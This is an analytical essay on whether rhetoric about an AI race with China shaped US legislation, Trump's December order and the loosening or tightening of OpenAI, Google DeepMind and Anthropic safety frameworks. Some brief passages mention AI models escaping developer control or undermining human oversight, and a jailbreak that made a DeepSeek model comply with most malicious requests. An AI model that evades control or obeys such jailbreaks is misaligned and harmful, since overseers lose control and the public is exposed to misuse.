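Members of Congress tended to cite the race in support of causes they already cared about. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, cited it to defend tax credits for clean energy, pointing out that China had added eight times as much generating capacity as America in 2024. Shontel Brown of Ohio cited it in asking for apprenticeships, Raja Krishnamoorthi in arguing against deporting foreign researchers, and Jill Tokuda of Hawaii in opposing cuts at the agency that houses CAISI. Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda may have wanted AI safety rules anyway, just as Sacks already wanted deregulation.

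The requests were also modest. Even Clark, whose company is the one most associated with safety, asked for more federal testing capacity but not yet for a requirement to use it. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked him whether high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks, Clark said it was too early and that government and industry should first agree on the tests.

The fate of the members' bills fits this pattern. Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act, which would have required AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people, did not pass in 2025. On the day of the hearing, he and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, announced a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. That bill didn't pass on its own either, but in December Congress used the annual defence bill to bar DeepSeek from Pentagon systems and to make the Pentagon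 set up a committee on AGI and its risks. Congress gave American developers no new duty to make their models safe.

### California and New York

The Senate's vote left the states free to act. On 29 September Newsom signed SB 53, which Scott Wiener had written after the veto of SB 1047. SB 53 drew on a report by experts Newsom had asked for advice.

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping to kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report about it. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and they may not punish employees who report serious risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.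 Wiener left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

OpenAI came closest to invoking China. In August it asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. It also asked him to imagine how the Space Race would have gone if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry. Anthropic, which also believes that America must stay ahead of China, endorsed the bill in September. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one, as Clark had told Moulton in June. Newsom presented the law as a balance between protecting the public and letting the industry grow, much as he had presented his veto a year earlier.

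Companies had less to lose from SB 53 than from the bill Newsom had vetoed, and it was harder to tell states to wait because Congress had failed to act.

New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by large majorities. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that moved it much closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, a stricter deadline than California's usual one.

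In New York, the China argument came mainly from Leading the Future. In November it picked its first target, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly and was running for Congress. It said laws like his would help China win. The campaign came months after the legislature had voted, so it can't have affected that vote, but it could have affected the amendments. Hochul explained the amendments differently, saying she wanted New York and California to share a standard while Washington failed to provide one. Technology companies had also lobbied her for months. The final version resembles California's law, which makes her explanation credible, but she could also have chosen that text because of the lobbying.

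### The defence bill and the December order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans were considering putting it into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump backed the idea on social media and warned that China would easily catch up if America kept 50 different sets of state rules. Around the same time, an arm of Leading the Future began a $10 million advertising campaign for a national framework.

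The attempt to put the provision in the defence bill failed, even though an argument about China ought to be most persuasive there. Governors and state lawmakers from both parties objected again, several prominent Republicans joined them, and Scalise said in early December that leaders would look for another place for the provision. The final bill also omitted a proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, which Nvidia had opposed. Congress therefore turned down both a measure that would have weakened safety rules and one that would have kept chips from China, although supporters of both cited the same race.

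On 11 December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He wrote that America was in a race with adversaries for supremacy and that, to win, its AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". At the signing he named China and said its companies had the advantage of going to a single government for approval.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with listed laws, reviving the method that had caused Cruz so much trouble in June. Finally, he asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave states free to protect children, an exemption apparently prompted by Blackburn's revolt.

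Talk of a race with China came before the order, and Trump gave the race as his main reason for signing it. But he had also failed twice to get the policy through Congress, and the industry had been asking for it all year. His decision on chips also casts doubt on whether the race was his main reason. On 8 December, three days before he signed the order, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. These were much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there. Trump could have believed that state laws like Colorado's rules on hiring software would let China win and that selling it better chips would not, especially if winning meant getting the world to run on American hardware. It seems more likely that he wanted both policies for other reasons, and that the race was a persuasive argument for only the order.

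## Company policy changes in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI, Meta and Google rewrote safety promises in 2024 and 2025. Meta and Google referred to geopolitics when they loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI and Google referred instead to other AI developers when they changed their frontier safety policies, which cover catastrophic risks.

### Opening models to the military

In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or injure people. Without mentioning China, it said that it wanted simpler rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency.

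In October 2024 OpenAI published a statement arguing that democracies should lead in AI, and in December it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to defend against drones. OpenAI's executives may already have believed in January that democracies should lead, but they made it part of their public case only after changing the policy.

Meta cited competition with China when it relaxed the ban on military use in the licence for its Llama models, which anyone can download. On 4 November 2024 it exempted American defence and security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that China and other competitors were racing to build their own open models, and that it was in America's interest for American ones to succeed.

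Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. The report gave Meta a good argument, because its ban had evidently failed to stop Chinese researchers and mostly restricted people who obeyed licences. It was also an embarrassing story that Meta had to answer. Either reason would lead the company to talk about China, so the announcement doesn't show how much Meta cared about the race itself.

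Google made the most sweeping change. Its 2018 AI Principles had included a passage titled "AI applications we will not pursue" (Love, Solon and Alba, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, 2025), which ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (TRT World, *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare*, 2025). Google deleted the passage on 4 February 2025 and instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence (SiliconANGLE, *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025).

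Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They described a "global competition" for AI leadership and wrote that democracies should lead it, Fortune (2025) reported. They did not name China. They also wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that countless organisations build on, a reason unrelated to geopolitics (quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*, 2025).

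Hassabis and Manyika never mentioned the deleted promises. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a Google spokesperson pointed to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained about this vagueness in a letter published by his office. Google gave "global competition" as its reason for new principles in general, so readers had to infer that it was also the reason for dropping the weapons pledge.

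Google had adopted the pledge in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had warned the Senate about falling behind Chinese competitors. People were already making the race argument when Google made its promise, so that argument alone cannot explain why Google later withdrew the pledge.

Several things other than competition with China could explain why Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Google had been seeking Pentagon work again for years. OpenAI and Meta had already opened their models to the military, and Google's chief executive had attended Trump's inauguration two weeks before the change. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company that wanted those contracts would have had reason to drop the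 pledge even if it had no view on China.

### Why military limits are a different kind of promise

A limit on military use restricts what certain customers may do with a model. A frontier safety policy restricts the developer, whoever the customer is, because a sufficiently capable model could escape its developer's control or help a terrorist make a pathogen. A company can adopt either restriction without the other, so one that sells to the Pentagon can still test every model for months.

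The China argument also applies differently to limits on military use and limits on dangerous capabilities. Someone who thinks democracies need stronger armed forces than China's has a direct reason to let those forces use American AI. But a model that can help make a pathogen is just as dangerous whichever country is ahead. To justify loosening its safeguards against that danger, a company would also have to argue that they slow it down enough to affect the race, and that losing would be worse than the added risk.

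The military changes count as weakened safety commitments, since Google and OpenAI had promised to limit their systems because of the harm those systems could do. They are the period's clearest examples of companies weakening a promise amid talk of geopolitical competition, but they are poor evidence about whether such talk makes companies careless about catastrophic risk.

### What OpenAI changed in its safety framework

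On 7 February 2025, in a progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) repeated its 2023 rule for releasing models. On 15 April it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework without that rule. The table compares *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023) with *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025).

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
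| Releasing a model | Remaining risk must be "medium" or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | It had not used the lower risk levels in practice |
| Persuasion | Tracked as a catastrophic risk | Left to other company policies | It does not fit the definition of severe harm |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Moved to a list for further research | Full study requires classified information |
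| Retesting | Whenever effective computing power more than doubles | No fixed trigger | None |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors review test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | None |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | Lower priority | Continuous adversarial testing is more durable |
| Evidence that safeguards work | Repeat the capability tests with safeguards on | A separate report assessing each safeguard | The old method was flawed |
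| A rival releases a dangerous model | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions | The rival would already have raised the risk |

The new release rule is hard to classify as stronger or weaker than the old one. The old rule had a fixed threshold, but OpenAI checked it by running capability tests on the safeguarded model, which could score below the threshold simply by refusing to answer. The new rule uses a better test, whether the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker, but OpenAI's own leaders decide what counts as enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

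OpenAI loosened some rules without listing those changes among its main ones. In 2023 it promised to test versions of a model trained further for the specific misuse being tested, to see the worst an attacker could achieve. In 2025 it instead promised to test versions that rarely refuse requests, and gave further training as an example of what it might add if it planned to release a model's weights. Testing without the further training is cheaper and faster, but it could miss abilities that only such training brings out.

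OpenAI also tightened some rules. The 2023 version placed a model in the most dangerous cybersecurity category if it could find and exploit serious flaws "across all software projects" on its own. The new version requires only that it can do so in many well-defended critical systems, a threshold a model would reach sooner. OpenAI also added safeguards against a model that acts against human wishes, including when its own staff use the model on a large scale.

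OpenAI's commitments to protect model weights became much more specific. In 2023 it promised to harden its security before a model became dangerous and listed measures that this "might require". In 2025 it committed to strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and regular outside audits. OpenAI listed no other specific safeguard for a model that could greatly speed up AI research at the lower of its two danger thresholds.

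### The clause about rivals

The most controversial addition lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a type of danger if another company releases a model that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

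Critics who read only the short version of the clause could easily miss these important conditions. Fortune (2025) quoted critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk.

Even so, the clause lets the least careful developer set the minimum. Suppose, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, that OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse are at 8 and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards at 2. OpenAI could justify lowering its own to 3 by arguing that terrorists can use the rival's model anyway, so a stricter OpenAI model protects few people. This argument may hold if anyone can download the rival's model. It is less convincing if the rival could still fix its safeguards or withdraw the model, because OpenAI would be adding a second source of danger and reducing the pressure on the rival to improve.

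Anthropic had already added an exception similar to OpenAI's to its policy in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1.

OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer" and does not mention nationality, so it would apply to a careless release by Google or Elon Musk's xAI as well as one by DeepSeek.

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan on 13 March, a month before it published the new framework. The proposals mention China more than 30 times, according to Transformer, but the framework never does.

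OpenAI's silence on geopolitics in its 2025 policy is weak evidence by itself, because a company has no particular need to discuss the subject in a technical policy. But OpenAI had named foreign adversaries in the 2023 version. It gave "Russian disinformation groups" as an example of hackers whom a model might help, and expected foreign disinformation groups to try to steal a highly persuasive model. OpenAI removed both references in 2025, a month after writing at length to the White House about a foreign threat.

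The audience probably explains much of the difference. The White House had asked for advice on its plan, and OpenAI opened its reply by quoting Trump's order on sustaining America's "global dominance" in AI. Just Security described the replies from companies and other groups as visions for advancing American technological leadership without stifling innovation. Anyone answering such a request would have had reason to mention foreign competitors.

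The policies OpenAI requested would also have helped its business, and it would have wanted most of them even if its only competitors had been American. It wanted the right to train on copyrighted material, relief from state laws and faster approval to sell to federal agencies, which it said took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) highlighted the first two requests. OpenAI also wanted allied countries to ban some Chinese AI products, which led the Internet Governance Project (2025) to accuse it of "preaching freedom and innovation while making a case for market restriction and protectionism".

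The harder question is whether the concerns in the submission explain anything in the framework that commercial rivalry does not.

OpenAI may have had DeepSeek's R1 in mind when it wrote the clause about rivals. The clause covers releases such as a capable Chinese model with weak safeguards that anyone can download, and OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek's models "more willingly generate how-to's for illicit and harmful activities". But Anthropic's policy already had a similar exception, so a company could want such a clause even before R1. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that parts of its new framework paralleled Anthropic's policy.

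Fear of China does not easily explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the policy that can block a release. In the submission, OpenAI proposed that the government check foreign models for "malign influence". A company mainly worried about authoritarian propaganda would have had a good reason to keep testing whether its own models could produce it. OpenAI said that persuasion needed society-wide solutions and that it would continue to investigate influence operations.

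China could matter most to companies' security policies. OpenAI asked the government for classified intelligence about threats, including Chinese economic espionage, and a month later published stricter controls against theft. OpenAI did not name any country as the reason for the controls, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would also want to protect its models from criminals and American competitors. If concern about China did contribute to the controls, this would be a case of talk of a race reinforcing safety.

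Commercial explanations cover more of the changes. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI had also warned in February that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have earned a "high" rating under the old framework. It therefore needed to decide what would make such a model safe enough to sell. In July it released ChatGPT agent, its first product rated "high" under the new framework, with extra safeguards.

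Executives may still have worried about China in private and loosened the policy as a result, but OpenAI's internal drafts are not public.

The two documents may still have reinforced each other. In March, OpenAI requested federal protection from state safety laws. That protection would have left its own framework as one of the main limits on what it could release, and in April it made the framework easier to adjust. If OpenAI had won the protection by citing competition with China, losing an outside check on a voluntary policy would have weakened safety, even if the China argument had no influence on the policy itself.

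### Google DeepMind's two revisions

On 4 February 2025, Google used a geopolitical argument for replacing its weapons pledge but not for updating its catastrophic-risk policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. Deleting the pledge made military sales easier. The post about the pledge's replacement, which Hassabis co-wrote, discussed democracies and global competition. Hassabis was also among the leaders of the framework update, but Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) mentioned neither China nor geopolitics and called security "a collective-action problem" among AI developers.

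Google DeepMind's original policy (Google DeepMind, 2024) was firmer about stopping than its February 2025 update. Under the original, if a model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" development or release, or add other protections. Under the update, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a response plan "may involve" a pause. The company had also aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training, but now said only that it intended to test them "regularly". It added that its adoption of the policy "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

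On the other hand, if a model had reached a dangerous level, the company now required an internal body to approve a written case for the model's safety before general release. It began to address the risk that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. It also recommended a level of protection against theft for each dangerous capability, which it had not done in 2024.

In September the company issued a third version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). It removed the sentence about its adoption depending on others, but lets Google consider competitors' behaviour in individual decisions. If similar models are already public and have few safeguards, Google can now treat this as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. The third version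 also removed the reference to putting development on hold.

The third version is also stricter in some parts. Google added manipulation as a severe risk, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains the changes by citing Google's research and its work with outside experts, and does not mention China.

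The security levels Google recommends are more direct evidence of how much it worried about foreign theft. They come from the RAND think tank's 1-to-5 scale. Level 2 is meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 4 is the lowest level meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable states. Google recommends level 2 for models that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It admits that "well-resourced state actors" might want the cyberattack models, but thinks better defences would limit the harm and that stronger security would slow innovation too much. Google would probably have chosen a higher level if its main fear had been Chinese spies.

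Google reserves level 4, its strictest protection against model theft, for models that could fully automate AI research, and says the whole industry must adopt it. That requirement is reasonable, since spies who can't steal Google's model could steal a similar one from another company. But it also makes the protection conditional on what competitors do.

Summits and laws explain some of these revisions better than the China argument does. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that Google's February framework came a week before the Paris summit, the deadline by which companies that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed to publish their policies. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, lists manipulation among four risks for developers to assess. Google signed the code that summer and added manipulation to its framework in September. OpenAI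 later wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it manages the risks covered by California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

### Companies that used the argument differently

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. Twenty had promised to publish one. The twelve include Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, which did not need an argument about America beating China to publish theirs. Two other companies outside the American debate, Mistral of France and Samsung of South Korea, had made the same promise but were not on the list.

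Meta mentioned China when it opened Llama to the American military, then published its first frontier safety policy three months later. The Paris summit deadline probably explains the timing. Talking about the race evidently did not stop Meta from adding a safety commitment, although a first policy is easier to announce than a restriction on a product already for sale.

Anthropic made the argument about a race with China at least as seriously as OpenAI did. In January 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, responded to DeepSeek's R1 by calling for tighter chip controls. In May the company applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Google also made the argument in its submission on the AI Action Plan, which Abiri quotes, describing a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions.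 Six months later, Google tightened some parts of its safety framework and loosened others.

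## February 2026: Anthropic removes its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. Its executives gave competition as one of the reasons. The documents mostly suggest that they did not mean competition from China, although few AI companies have argued as insistently as Anthropic that America must stay ahead of China.

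### The old promise

Under the old policy, Anthropic set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Once a model reached a threshold, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's summary of the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards.

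The promise always had an exception, which was very narrow in 2023. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help stop it. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any developer that reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate.

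### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

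Anthropic therefore kept only the commitments it expected to meet whatever other companies did. It turned the more ambitious ones into recommendations for the whole industry, and said it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training and release, with an exception for careless rivals | Delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors |
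| Existing safeguards against biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Protecting models from state-backed thieves | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's work | Anthropic must show how it has limited the danger of the model pursuing its own aims | No such duty at this level |
| Plans for future safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public roadmap of specific goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
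| Public reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Overall risk reports every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Outside review | Outside experts give input | Required if a model is extremely capable and the public report leaves out important details |

Anthropic weakened its promises about future models, kept its existing safeguards, and promised to disclose more. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must explain this in its risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve that report.

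The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but not necessarily to delay while it does so.

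This leaves out the situation in which a pause would be hardest. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have highly capable models, and OpenAI and Google have excellent safeguards. If xAI then builds an equally capable model with poor safeguards, Anthropic no longer has to delay under either promise, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. The same would be true if the careless company were in Beijing.

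According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. They say it now starts with weaker safeguards and will add to them if competitors are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

### Four revisions by July

Readers complained that the new text was unclear, and Anthropic (2026) responded on 2 April with version 3.1, which says that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. This wording is a little stronger than the February text and much weaker than the 2023 promise.

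Some of the other revisions tightened the policy and others loosened it. In April the company let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. It also clarified that AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed progress by a similar amount. The May rewrite of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is hard to classify as stricter or looser.

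In October Anthropic also planned a framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Which competitors?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the best-known explanation in an interview with TIME. He said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*). He did not name a country in that remark.

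The company's written explanations don't name China either. The longest is Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite, and the document gives his personal views.

| Text | Mentions of China | Other developers | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, version 3.0 | 0 | They might move ahead with weak protections | Outside bodies should judge developers' safety, under rules that countries harmonise |
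| Announcement of version 3.0 | 0 | The strongest safeguards may be impossible without them | An "anti-regulatory political climate" is part of the problem |
| Karnofsky's post | 0 | Some would treat a pause as an opportunity | Its absence is sad, but did not prompt the rewrite |
| Policy, version 3.4 | 0 | As in version 3.0 | As in version 3.0 |

By contrast, the word "competitor" appears ten times in version 3.0, counting headings. Karnofsky writes that some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would welcome a pause by Anthropic, but declines to name them. He could have meant Chinese companies, American ones or both.

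Any company that was pulling ahead of Anthropic in February 2026 was almost certainly American. Three months later, Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A short pause would therefore have helped OpenAI and Google long before it helped DeepSeek.

Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's highest requirements could mean pausing for years. During a pause that long, Chinese developers could have overtaken Anthropic, but so could several American ones. Anthropic's stated reason would therefore have been just as good if China had had no AI industry.

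The new policy on theft also suggests that fear of China was not the main reason Anthropic loosened its rules. Anthropic no longer commits to protecting against hackers from the most capable states and instead lists that protection as a recommendation for the industry, although it kept a goal of researching much stronger security. A company that mainly feared China would have had good reason to keep that commitment.

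China could still have mattered indirectly. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) complains that the government now puts "AI competitiveness and economic growth" first and that safety has made little progress in Washington. Politicians often justified that shift by talking about China. Their rhetoric may have discouraged federal regulation, and the lack of regulation may have made Anthropic's promise look hopeless. Even if each of these two steps had an independent 50% chance of being right, the whole explanation would have a 25% chance.

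### What Anthropic says about China

Anthropic talks about China mainly when it wants something from the government. In his essay on DeepSeek's R1, Amodei called for tighter chip controls. Sixteen months later, on 14 May 2026, the company made the case at greater length in *2028*, a paper that describes two possible outcomes of the competition.

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, partly because they have smuggled in chips, rented computing power abroad and trained on the outputs of American models. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, but ends the paper by supporting those who want American and allied democracies to be "winning in 2028".

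In the paper, Anthropic warns that if Chinese companies are close behind, American companies will feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also cites a test in which a common trick for bypassing safeguards led a DeepSeek model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic thinks a large lead would give democracies room to be careful and make China more willing to negotiate on safety. The same argument for a wider gap follows from the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model.

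However, a larger lead over China would do little about the problem Anthropic described in February. Even if Chinese developers fell two years behind, OpenAI and Google would still be close to Anthropic, so it would lack the clear lead over its competitors that could require it to delay a dangerous model.

In the paper, Anthropic asks for tighter chip controls, action against copying of American models, and support for American AI exports. Unlike OpenAI in March 2025, it does not ask the government to relax any safety rule, but it doesn't propose any safety duty for American developers. Most of its requests are redirection, with safety as one of the reasons. They also suit its business, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. In October 2026, Amodei cited the company's refusal to serve firms under Chinese control when defending its record, according to Constantin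 (2026) in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic used the China argument to loosen its own policy. As with OpenAI's two documents in 2025, the audience may explain some of the difference. But Kaplan and Karnofsky were defending an unpopular decision, and China would have been a convenient excuse, so it is slightly surprising that they didn't use it.

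### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic's earlier behaviour also counts against a simple link between race talk and weaker safety. It applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 only four months after Amodei's essay on DeepSeek.

Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It also limited how much data could leave its systems, which makes a large model harder to steal. But the classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys customers, and teams across the company had to help run them. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the old policy.

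The change was partly a tightening, but in the same month Anthropic also narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that the company no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

Anthropic was calling for a lead over China both before it tightened its safeguards in 2025 and before it dropped its commitment to pause in 2026, so that rhetoric can't explain why the decisions differed. The likely explanation is that Anthropic was able to meet the 2025 safeguards without stopping development but doubted it could do the same with the next ones.

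### Other explanations

Commercial pressure played some part in the change. A week before it, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted struggling to balance safety with commercial pressure. Karnofsky writes more frankly that declaring that a model had passed one of the highest thresholds "could be extremely damaging to the company", because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. Companies rarely admit to commercial motives, so this is better evidence than a press release about principles.

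Karnofsky's main explanation, though, is that the old policy was badly designed. It was hard to judge whether a model had crossed its thresholds. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't show that the risk was low. But it couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. The threshold for AI research, which was whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, was also hard to judge. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not do that job, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out. It removed the threshold two weeks later.

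Some of the required safeguards also looked unattainable. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw "enormous" pressure inside the company to declare that models fell short of the thresholds, though he does not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. The design problems were real, but they are hard to separate from commercial pressure, because a requirement is most likely to seem badly designed when meeting it would stop a company from selling its product.

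The lack of regulation may explain why Anthropic dropped the promise, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why it did so in February 2026. The company lists it among its reasons, and Semafor noted that both Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help. But Karnofsky says he had long known that strong regulation was unlikely.

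Pressure from the Pentagon is another possible explanation for the change. The department was in a dispute with Anthropic in the same weeks, because the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An Enterprise AI World headline said Anthropic had rolled back its pledge "amid threats" from the department. The timing looks suspicious, but Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before the change. Anthropic had also written at least one goal in its new roadmap by 19 February 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

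Dropping the commitment to pause would not have given the Pentagon what it wanted, since the dispute was about how the military could use existing models. Anthropic did not change its position on those uses, and the Pentagon later designated it a supply-chain risk. The dispute could have affected when Anthropic published its new policy, but probably not the policy's content.

Karnofsky says he started proposing changes in February 2025, only a few weeks after R1's release, so the China explanation remains possible. However, he had joined Anthropic full time that January to work mainly on this policy, which is a simpler explanation for the timing. The date also comes from Karnofsky himself, who had an interest in showing that the decision was not hasty.

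### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky denies that getting one company to pause alone was ever a main aim of such policies. He helped METR develop the idea for them in 2023, and METR's first article about them suggested an exception for cases where other developers rushed ahead. But he accepts that readers easily got the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible.

Critics had good reason to think Anthropic meant its commitment to pause. An Anthropic employee had defended responsible scaling policies in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier description of these policies as commitments to delay development "if needed". The commenter conceded that this did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to assume an exception for when rivals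 did not delay.

The critics are right that Anthropic withdrew a promise, even though it had always reserved the right to change the policy. In version 3.0, the company removed its general duty to pause, although no careless rival had yet triggered the 2024 exception. This made the exception, which Anthropic might have had to justify in an emergency, its normal policy.

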